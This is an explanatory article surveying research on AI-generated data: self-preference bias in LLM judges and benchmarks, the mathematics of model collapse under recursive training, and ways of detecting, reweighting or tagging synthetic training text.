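### Preference leakage through training data

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger one. A judge can also favour students trained on its own output or a related model's, even if they come from a different developer. This bias is called preference leakage.

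Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured it by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The copies then competed on two benchmarks, with the three larger models as judges. For two of these models, a and b, the leakage score is:

score = ½ · [(W(a,a) − M(a)) / M(a) + (W(b,b) − M(b)) / M(b)]

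W(a,b) is the win rate that judge b gives to a's student, and M(a) is the average of W(a,a) and W(a,b). If both judges give a student the same win rate, its contribution to the score is zero, however good or bad the student is.

For example, suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's judging puts its student's win rate 10 points above average, a relative increase of 20%. Gemini's judging helps its own student by the same amount, so the leakage score is 20%.

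The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. These are the results for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between judge and data source | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
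| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a first student learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second student. The judge favoured the second student almost as much as one trained directly on the judge's own text. Within a model family, leakage was greater when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the data. Data from GPT-4o caused some leakage when GPT-4 Turbo judged, but little when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

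Leakage doesn't always occur. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, the leakage score was about zero even when each judge had generated its own student's training data. The two judges may have similar preferences. Leakage also depended on the training method, averaging 23.6% when students were trained to imitate the larger models' answers but only 5.2% when they were trained on those models' judgments of pairs of answers.

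The score doesn't use human judgments, so it can show that judges tend to favour their own students, but not which judge is right. Evidence from real leaderboards is limited. Li and colleagues treat three versions of Vicuna as students of GPT-4. On average, these ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. Other differences between the two leaderboards could explain such a small gap.

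### When a model writes the test

A model can gain an advantage by writing the questions, even if it doesn't grade the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which all three then translated into English. An independent program scored the translations. The researchers compared each model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two:

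| Model | Advantage from writing the test | Advantage from writing and judging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 places | 0.26 places |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 places | 0.29 places |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 places | 0.55 places |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can change the rankings just by writing the test. An advantage of 0.1 to 0.2 places could reverse the order of two closely ranked models, but the models also acted as judges in the tests that produced the clearest reversals, where every model ranked itself first.

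The likely cause of this advantage is that models write repetitively in languages they are weak in, reusing a few patterns of their own that they then translate better than their rivals do. When the researchers kept only the most varied quarter of each model's passages, the advantage shrank for all three. It also nearly vanished when the models wrote the passages in English. On open-ended chatbot questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude had almost no advantage, while GPT-4.1 still had one of about 0.2 places.

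A later study, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the damage stays local. It tested how well 21 models work as judges. A model wrote pairs of conversations and planted one flaw in each pair, and the judges had to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh.

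The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 would mean no change. These 19 included models closely related to the two writers, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the writers' movement may be due to chance, because the second test had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first.

Both studies found that a model gains an advantage on questions it wrote, but they differ in how much this affects the rest of the ranking. With three models, one model's false advantage distorts most of the ranking. With 21, an operator can leave out the model that wrote the questions, or test it on another model's questions, and keep the other results.

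### When a model labels search results

Search benchmarks, known as test collections, consist of queries and labels for how relevant each passage is to a query. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied a collection of 82 queries with labels from human experts and GPT-4. They estimated how GPT-4's labels changed two standard measures, NDCG and MAP, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system ranks relevant passages near the top.

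GPT-4's labels raised scores by 0.207 on NDCG and 0.069 on MAP, mainly because the model accepted borderline passages that the experts had rejected. Search systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.032 on MAP, but their extra gain of 0.018 on NDCG was not statistically significant.

The general increase in scores is much larger than the favouritism, but it distorts a ranking less because it raises every system's score. It would mislead a team that compared this year's score under GPT-4's labels with last year's under human labels. Rahmani and colleagues consider GPT-4's labels more reliable for choosing between two systems, although they tested only one collection.

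### Comparing the remedies

**Human-written anchor items** are questions or verdicts from people that an operator keeps alongside the AI-made ones. They show how far an AI judge's verdicts differ from people's, so the operator can correct for the difference. Li and colleagues tested a similar correction, using a separate set of comparisons to adjust GPT-4's verdicts. Measured against human verdicts, GPT-4's bias towards its student models fell from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers didn't help.

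Anchors are too expensive to settle close contests, because estimating a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 independent comparisons. People also disagree. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. The operator must also keep annotators from asking a chatbot, and ICML's experience with its reviewers suggests that this is difficult.

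**Judges from unrelated families** are cheaper, and the leakage results suggest that even a more distant relative removes most of the bias. But unrelated judges can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated. With k judges and an average correlation r, a panel is worth about this many independent votes:

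effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. A panel can therefore balance out judges' biases toward their own model families without being much more accurate than two good judges.

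A balanced panel can also put newcomers at a disadvantage. If it has one judge from each large developer, each of those developers' models gets a vote from a judge that favors it, and a newcomer's model gets none. Leaving out any judge related to either competitor would be fairer, but the operator would have to know which models are related.

**Recorded lineage** would provide that information. It would list the models that wrote each competitor's training data and each benchmark's questions and labels. This is the most precise remedy because it removes only the judges and questions that pose a risk. But it depends on developers' honesty, and most don't disclose their training data. Omitting even small amounts of AI-written data would matter, since Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of such data and had no clear safe level.

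Lineage might be partly detectable. A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the students' answers identified the right student 82.4% of the time, although it had only three to choose from. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would not work.

### AI against human, or related against unrelated?

When AI models are ranked on a benchmark that AI wrote, the useful distinction is between models related to the one that wrote it and models that aren't. Readers can work out which scores to distrust if they know which model wrote the benchmark, but not if they know only that AI did. GPT-5.5's conversations produced a misleading rank for GPT-5.5 and usable ranks for most of its competitors. Discarding them because AI wrote them would have meant losing a good test for 19 models to fix a problem with one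 or two.

The distinction between human and AI still matters when people compete with models, as when a benchmark compares human experts' answers with a model's. Switching to an AI judge from another model family may not help, because models from different developers can share a preference for AI-written text, as they did when choosing product descriptions. Such a comparison needs human judges, or at least human verdicts to correct the AI ones.

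## When does training on AI output damage a model?

A model is most at risk when it learns only from the output of the model before it. Each generation then loses some rare cases, and no other data restores them. The result is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Errors usually stay limited if developers keep the original human data, and they can even shrink if new human data keeps arriving. Real training is much closer to these safer settings. Even without collapse, a model may learn less from AI text than from the same amount of new human text.

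### A bell curve that copies itself

The simplest example uses a bell curve, or normal distribution. A model of it has only two numbers to learn: the mean and the variance, which measures spread. Suppose the data are people's heights, and each generation works like this:

1. Estimate the mean and variance from n heights.
2. Draw n artificial heights from the curve with that mean and variance.
3. Discard the old heights and start again with the artificial ones.

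Maximum likelihood, the usual method of estimation, picks the mean and variance that make the observed heights most probable. Its variance estimate is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. If the true variance is V, the expected estimate from a sample of n heights is (1 − 1/n) · V.

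With 100 heights, the first error is only 1%. But the next generation treats the narrower curve as the truth and shrinks it again, so the expected variance after k generations is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ · V. This is how much of the original variance remains on average:

| Heights per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
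| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The curve also drifts, because each estimated mean is a little off and the next generation starts from that estimate. With 100 heights per generation, the mean after 100 generations is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from its true value.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n stops the variance from shrinking on average, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in a single run still tends to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average across runs up while the rest shrink. Random sampling error therefore causes the collapse, compounding across generations.

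The number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. Ott (2025) showed in *Context Collapse* that collapse doesn't happen if the dataset grows fast enough. For example, if the first generation uses 100 heights and each later generation uses twice as many as the last, about 98% of the variance survives however long the loop runs.

### What text loses

In text, the ends of the bell curve correspond to rare words, names and facts. Suresh and colleagues also analysed a minimal language model that stores only how often each word occurs. It generates a new text of the same length, and the next model learns its word frequencies from that text. A word that happens not to appear gets a frequency of zero, so no later model can generate it.

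If a rare word appeared c times in the original text, the probability that it survives k generations is about 1 − exp(−c · gₖ). Here g₁ is 1, and each later value is 1 − exp(−g), where g is the value before it. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Appearances in the original | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
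| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 86% |

Common words last for many generations, but a surname or regional expression that appears once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first. A model could lose many such words and still get a good average test score, because most text consists of common words.

Real language models can give some probability to a phrase they have never seen, so they lose rare wording more slowly than this word counter does. But people often run them at settings that favour likely words, which removes rare wording faster than random sampling would.

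### The 2024 warning

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguished early collapse, when a model starts to lose rare cases, from late collapse, when its output hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They concluded that indiscriminate training on AI output causes "irreversible defects".

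Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Training it further on Wikipedia text reduced its perplexity on that text from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation of every passage in the training set, and the next generation trained on the resulting dataset, which was the same size as the original. Perplexity on real text rose over the generations, although the later models still learned part of the task. The later models' output contained more and more text that the first model would have been very likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced, so the models were losing variety and also accumulating new mistakes.

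Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation in a second run, in which each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The two runs aren't strictly comparable, because the second used ten passes through the data instead of five. The models also generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss of variety worse because it searches for the most probable continuation and so avoids rare wording.

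Shumailov and colleagues identified two causes of collapse besides sampling error. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a curve with one peak to data with two, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Larger samples don't remove these errors, so the slow collapse of the bell curve is only limited reassurance about language models.

After a model collapses, a developer who still has the original text can train a new model on it. Inside a closed loop, recovery is nearly impossible because a lost word cannot return. Later accounts sometimes repeat the warning about collapse without its conditions, as Xie and Hu (2026) do when they write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that recovery is nearly impossible.

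### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example and in Shumailov and colleagues' first run, each new dataset replaced the old one. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding the new data to the old instead.

Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns the weights from T examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². It then labels the same inputs itself, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those labels. The expected error of the m-th model is:

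replacement: E · m

accumulation: E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²)

Here E is the first model's error, σ²d / (T − d − 1). The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Accumulation helps because the m-th batch makes up only 1/m of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the weights 1/m as much and adds 1/m² as much to the squared error.

A larger dataset alone would not have the same effect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the original data but having the latest model generate as many labels as accumulation would have provided. The table shows the error as a multiple of E:

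| Model | Replacement | Replacement with growing dataset | Accumulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The figure of 1.645 depends on strong assumptions:

- The true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly.
- The inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and T is at least d + 2.
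- Every generation reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of labels, with independent noise of the same size.
- The developer keeps everything and fits the weights by ordinary least squares.

Language models don't meet these conditions, so the exact limit doesn't apply to them. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose over the generations under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Under replacement, it rose faster when the models generated text at a low temperature, which favours likely words.

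Even the "real" data in this experiment was AI-generated, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset. Keeping a good dataset in the training mix protected the later models, regardless of who had written it.

Accumulation worked less well for one type of image model, trained on photographs of faces. The model's error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and it stopped generating details such as glasses.

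Even when a model's error stays limited, it can be much higher than it would have been with real data. In the regression example, the 100th model trains on 100 times as much data as the first, yet its error is 63% higher. If all 100 batches had been real, its error would have been roughly a hundredth of the first model's, provided that T is much larger than d. Accumulation prevents collapse here, but the AI-made labels add nothing useful.

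### When keeping the old data isn't enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the analysis of accumulation to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, assuming that no new human data arrives after the start. If small changes to a model's parameters cause only small, smooth changes in its probabilities, the models stay close to the truth with high probability, even as the human share of the data approaches zero. The data per generation needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately.

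Without smoothness, accumulation can fail as early as the second model. In one counterexample, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also place some probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a spike that narrows as that probability increases.

1. The first model fits n real numbers almost perfectly, but gives the range between 2 and 3 a tiny probability, on the order of 1/n.
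2. It generates n numbers. However large n is, there is a fixed chance that at least one of them falls between 2 and 3.
3. The second model trains on both sets. It can make the stray number seem extremely probable by putting a very narrow spike on it, which requires giving the whole range much more probability.
4. The second model now often generates numbers that never occur in reality, even though all the original data was in its training set.

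Barzilai and Shamir call this construction artificial and doubt that a similar failure could occur without such abrupt changes. The construction gives little reason to expect sudden collapse in a language model, but it disproves the claim that keeping the original data is always enough.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes how relevant variables can be lost before a model is fitted. When a dataset has thousands of variables, statisticians often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome. If earlier models generated the outcomes, the ranking of variables can change, and the final model cannot use a variable that was dropped. Adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank high enough in the combined data. More data makes a ranking more precise but doesn't correct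 systematic errors in it.

### What a fixed share of AI data costs

Adding more data may not dilute the harm if the AI share stays the same. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied linear models trained on a mixture in which the AI-made labels follow a slightly wrong relationship. As the dataset grows, the extra error approaches a floor:

floor = p² · D

Here p is the AI-made share of the training data, and D is the squared error that would remain after training on unlimited AI-made data alone. The fitted weights are an average of the right and wrong ones, so they are off by a fraction p of the difference between the two, and the squared error is p²D.

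Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even an AI share of 1% can stop a model from improving with more data. The formula supports this, but the floor is low when the AI share is small. It is 0.01% of D at a share of 1%, 1% of D at a share of 10%, and 25% of D at a share of 50%. With a small share, the floor matters mainly to a developer who has already made every other error tiny. The largest AI companies may be in that position, since they spend heavily on small improvements.

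They also found that AI-generated data that differs a lot from real data can harm larger models more. The theory predicts that beyond a certain model size, which can be extremely large for big datasets, increasing the size further may reduce the harm.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also starts from the error floor, but finds that AI data can help by reducing a model's systematic error.

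### When new human data keeps arriving

Whether there is an error floor depends on where the AI data comes from. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source that is always wrong in the same way, like an archive of answers from an old chatbot. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) assume that the AI data comes from the latest model, which improves as human data arrives. They proved that in this case any fixed share of new human data, however small, is enough for a model to approach the truth eventually.

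Their analysis returns to the bell curve, now with any number of dimensions. In each round, a batch of human data and output from the latest model joins everything collected so far. The next model trains on the whole collection without knowing which records are which. It approaches the truth if and only if this sum grows without limit:

Σ (human share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the collection)

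Each term is the share of the collection that consists of new human data. If all batches are the same size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the collection. These cases show where the boundary lies:

- **The human share stays at 1%.** The sum is about 0.01 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the error eventually disappears.
- **The human share falls as 1/ln t.** It approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum still grows without limit.
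- **The human share falls as 1/√t.** The sum levels off, and some error remains forever.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Turgeman and Tirer also calculated how much more data it takes to halve the squared error in the mean:

| AI share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times as much |

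When AI-generated records make up less than half of the training data, the model's error falls at the same rate as with purely human data, though from a higher level. Above half, the error falls much more slowly, and in one example with a 90% AI share, it rose by 25% before it started to fall. Identifying and removing AI records has a limited benefit when their share is below half, but above half the benefit keeps growing with the dataset.

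Graphite estimates that about half of new English-language articles are AI-generated, which would put the share close to this turning point. The comparison is only suggestive, because the turning point comes from a bell curve trained on its own output, and a language model trains on much more than new articles.

Turgeman and Tirer also tested the idea on a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, using a standard set of small photographs. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever new batches contained some real images, but never when they contained none. But when the AI share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest their simple model and training method may be responsible.

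In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) calculated how quickly old errors shrink when each model trains only on a mixture of new real data and the previous model's output. If a fraction h of the data is real, an error from m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − h)²ᵐ. After ten rounds, about 12% of an error remains with 10% real data, and about a millionth remains with 50%. Every round also adds new errors, so the total error doesn't disappear unless the new errors shrink too. The result applies only when each round's own error is small.

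### Which setting resembles real training?

Developers of large language models don't discard their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Anyone can also still use the pages from before ChatGPT in Common Crawl's archive. Replacement, the setting with the most alarming results, is therefore the least realistic one for these models.

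Accumulation is closer to how developers train models, but it doesn't match exactly. Developers filter their data and use some sources more than others, so a page that remains in the archive may have little influence on a new model. Filtering and reweighting could make the outcome better or worse than plain accumulation, depending on which text they remove or reduce. Developers also add AI text deliberately. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied two common kinds, rephrased web pages and generated textbooks.

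People also choose which AI output to publish. Someone who discards a wrong answer or corrects a draft adds information that the model didn't have. None of the basic loops include this. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even minimal outside feedback substantially reduced the risk of collapse. But selection can reduce variety if people mostly publish what is popular. Zhang and Chen cite a 2026 study by Qiao and colleagues in which biased selection sped up collapse.

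In the worst case, an opponent chooses which outputs to feed back. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a generator that sees examples from an unknown language and must learn to produce new, valid ones. The opponent can mix in the generator's earlier outputs, including its mistakes. This does no harm if a fixed number of examples would be enough for every language under consideration. If the number needed depends on the language, the opponent can sometimes make the task impossible. Real websites don't try to mislead a model this way, but the result shows that feedback alone doesn't determine the outcome.

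Finally, the web contains output from many models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIGMA* that most research on collapse follows a single model or a fixed chain of models. A mixture could be safer because unrelated errors partly cancel out. If ten equally inaccurate models contributed equally and their errors were independent, their average would have a tenth of each model's squared error. But models share many errors, as the panel of nine judges showed, and mixing their output would not remove those errors.

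Together, these conditions make a full collapse of large English-language models unlikely as long as people keep writing and developers keep the old data. Gradual losses are more plausible, especially where human text is scarce. In Google's 2011 study, about half of the Tagalog text already came from pages with automatic translation. A language with few writers has less old text to preserve, and AI output can more easily make up more than half of its new text. Many of its words also appear only a few times in any collection, so a model would lose them first.

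## Does separating AI text improve training?

Separating AI text from human text can improve a model, but the best results so far come from keeping at least some of the AI text. In small experiments, models trained on a mixture kept most of their quality when researchers sampled text that was probably AI-generated less often. Translation systems gained more from synthetic sentences when a tag marked them as synthetic. Some developers also generate text for training, and adding a moderate share of it to web text can speed up training. In these cases, the developer usually knew where the text came from and had chosen or checked it, which is rarely true of AI text that a crawler collects.

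A developer can drop AI text, reweight it, tag it so that the model can learn to distinguish it from human text, or keep it only if it passes a quality check. Only the quality check can work without information about which text is AI-generated.

### Sampling by detector score

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested reweighting on a mixture of texts without using any labels of their origin. They used two small models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and SmolLM2 with 360 million, and passages from Wikipedia. Each round worked like this:

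1. The latest model reads the first half of each passage and writes a new second half.
2. These AI-made passages join a pool that also contains human-written ones.
3. A detector estimates the probability q that each passage is AI-made.
4. The researchers draw passages at random, giving each a chance proportional to (1 − q)ᵇ. They draw 1.5 times as many passages as the pool contains, and can draw the same passage up to ten times.
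5. They train a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 or SmolLM2 on the drawn passages, and this copy writes the AI text for the next round.

The exponent b corrects for the detector's tendency to call too many texts AI-made. By the paper's formula, it is about 7.5. At that value, a passage with a 50% chance of being AI-made is over 80 times less likely to be drawn than one with a 10% chance, so in practice it is nearly excluded.

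The researchers compared the method with training on the whole pool and with a perfect filter that removed every AI-made passage. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on real Wikipedia text after nine rounds in which about a third of the pool was human-written.

| Model and how it picked words | First model | Whole pool | Weighted sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, from all words | 29.26 | 31.82 | 29.74 |
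| GPT-2, from the 50 likeliest | 29.25 | 31.33 | 29.47 |
| SmolLM2, low temperature | 13.36 | 13.95 | 13.62 |
| SmolLM2, from the 50 likeliest | 13.36 | 14.00 | 13.51 |

Weighted sampling prevented 56% to 90% of the deterioration. It also kept GPT-2's writing closer to human text. Across the three mixtures the researchers tried, it lowered perplexity by 1.5% to 7.4% compared with using the whole pool, apart from one outlier of 26%.

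When half of the pool was human-written, weighted sampling even beat the perfect filter. Drayson and colleagues conclude that adding well-chosen AI text to human text helps. Another explanation is that the weighted models trained for longer. The weighted sample was 1.5 times the size of the pool, so with a half-human pool it contained three times as many passages as the perfect filter left, and the paper mentions no extra training for the filtered models. A fair test would train both on the same number of passages.

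The experiment shows that an imperfect detector can protect a small model from the output of similar small models, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Every round restarted from a model that had already learned English from other data, so the experiment tested fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), not training from scratch. Drayson and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more, because they may be more prone to collapse. But larger models may also write text that is harder to detect, and the detector was already less accurate on an unfamiliar model's text.

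### How much weight should AI text get?

In simple cases, a developer who knows the origin of every record can calculate the best weights for real and synthetic data. Suppose the developer wants to estimate an average. Each round brings a new batch of real data, the developer no longer has the earlier batches, and the latest model generates a synthetic batch of the same size. The developer gives the real batch a weight of w and the synthetic batch a weight of 1 − w.

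Let v be the squared error from estimating the average with one real batch, and V the squared error that the process settles at. The synthetic batch has the previous model's error, V, plus sampling error of its own, v. This gives:

V = w² · v + (1 − w)² · (V + v)

Solving for V gives:

V = v · (w² + (1 − w)²) / (w · (2 − w))

| Weight of the real data | Long-run squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 · v |
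| 61.8% | 0.62 · v |
| 50% | 0.67 · v |
| 33.3% | 1.00 · v |
| 10% | 4.32 · v |

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) proves that, for several broad families of statistical models, the best weight for the real data is 1 divided by the golden ratio, or about 61.8%. It also shows that pooling the real and AI-generated data without weights is never the best choice, although with equal amounts the error is only slightly higher (0.67 instead of 0.62). *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) extends the result to regressions with more parameters than data points, which resemble neural networks more closely. The best weight for the real data differs from 61.8% in some of these cases, but it is always at least half.

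Synthetic data helps here only because the developer no longer has the earlier batches of real data. The latest model retains some information from those batches, and its synthetic data carries that information to the next model. A developer who kept every batch could train on all of them, and the error would fall towards zero. Privacy law can force a company to delete old records, so the assumption that old data is lost is sometimes realistic, though not for old web pages.

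The sampling errors in this calculation are also random, so they partly cancel out. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the best weight is close to zero for AI data that is always wrong in the same way. A language model's output contains both random and consistent errors, so these results give a developer a reason to try different weights but don't establish which one to use.

### Screening a whole collection

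Developers often choose between sources, such as a news archive and a forum, and don't need a verdict on each document. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection on three statistics:

- the variety of its vocabulary
- how quickly the frequency of its phrases drops from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is

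AI text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement between the models. A collection's score is the distance between its values on these three statistics and those of text from before AI writing became common, adjusted for how much each statistic normally varies and how the three are related. Errors on individual documents partly average out, so no single author's work has to be judged.

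The score ranked collections by how contaminated they were, even when the AI text came from held-out model families. Setting a threshold was harder because a simple one flagged clean collections four times as often as intended. A more careful method brought that rate close to the target.

Myakala and colleagues trained a small model on data contaminated with AI text and found no loss of accuracy, so pruning had no loss to reverse. They also warn that pruning more text than is actually AI-made can do harm. Their tests were small, but they show that detecting AI text in a dataset is not evidence that the text damages a model trained on it.

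### Tagging synthetic translations

Translation researchers found a way to use synthetic text without removing it or reducing its weight. Because human translations are scarce, they use a method called back-translation. The developer of an English-to-German system takes a sentence that a person wrote in German and has another system translate it into English. The new system then learns to translate the synthetic English into the human-written German.

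In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a special marker at the start of each synthetic English sentence. Ordinary sentences had no marker during training or use. The table shows BLEU scores (overlap with human translations), averaged across test sets except for Romanian, which has only one.

| Translation from English into | Human pairs only | Synthetic pairs added, no tag | Synthetic pairs added, with tag |
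| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 |
| Romanian | 28.3 | 32.6 | 33.0 |
| French | 32.8 | 29.2 | 34.1 |

The most striking result was for French, where adding 39 million untagged synthetic pairs to 41 million human pairs made the system worse, but adding the same synthetic pairs with tags improved it. A developer who had tried only untagged data would have discarded useful data. However, each version was trained only once, and the scores were lower than in earlier work with the same languages.

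A further test helps to explain why tags work. Earlier researchers had improved back-translation by dropping and shuffling words in the synthetic English, and thought the added variety helped. Caswell and colleagues suspected that scrambling helped only because it let the system recognize which sentences were synthetic. When they scrambled the human pairs too, removing that distinction, the German score fell from 34.7 to 32.1. Tagging the synthetic sentences raised it to 33.5.

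Tags also helped when the researchers repeated the process for Romanian, using an improved system to produce new synthetic sentences and then training again. The system with tags gained 0.7 points, while the system without them gained nothing. Repeating the process with tags made no difference for German, and Caswell and colleagues caution against reading much into either result.

Later studies mostly support tagging. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) measured a gain of 1.88 BLEU points for English–German but almost no difference for Vietnamese–English. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large multilingual translation project, separate tags for different kinds of secondary data worked better than one tag for all of them.

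Tagging may not work as well for chatbots. In back-translation, the AI-made sentence is the input, and the system still learns to write from human text. A chatbot trained on AI-written articles would learn to write from the AI text, so tagging would have to keep it from imitating that text when no tag was present. The translation studies don't test this. Developers also know which sentences their own systems translated, but to tag pages from the web they would need a detector or some other evidence of where the text came from.

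### Training on AI text deliberately

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study led by researchers at Meta, describes several developers who chose to train on synthetic text. Microsoft trained its Phi models on generated text in the style of textbooks. According to the Phi-4 report, such data improved reasoning but came with weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts. Meta trained Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage.

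These models differ from their competitors in many ways, so their success doesn't show how much the data contributed. The Meta study isolated the effect of the data by training more than 1,000 models from scratch with varying shares of synthetic text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. To make the synthetic text, the researchers had Mistral 7B either rephrase ordinary Common Crawl pages or write new textbook chapters based on keywords from those pages. They then measured how well each model predicted other human-written text.

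| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. That figure is rough, because the shares listed for that search include none between 20% and 50%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small training runs and rose in larger ones. High shares of synthetic text also hurt larger models more, so these figures may not apply to today's biggest models.

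Larger models did not always produce better training data. Pages rephrased by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those rephrased by one with 3 billion, but pages from a 70-billion model were no better than those from the 8-billion model and sometimes worse.

The study contradicts the idea that AI text in training data always hurts a model. But part of the gain may come from cleaning up the web text, because the researchers used unfiltered pages and had Mistral rewrite some of them in clear, well-structured English. Developers already filter their pages, so they might gain less. The study also covers only one round of training, so it can't show what would happen if each new model rephrased pages for the next.

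### Why chosen text differs from found text

The difference between rephrased pages and textbooks suggests one reason some synthetic data is safer. A rephrased page gets its content from a text outside the model, while a textbook chapter based on a few keywords gets most of its content from the model, along with the model's errors and gaps. An AI-written page on the web could have been produced either way, and a developer usually can't tell which.

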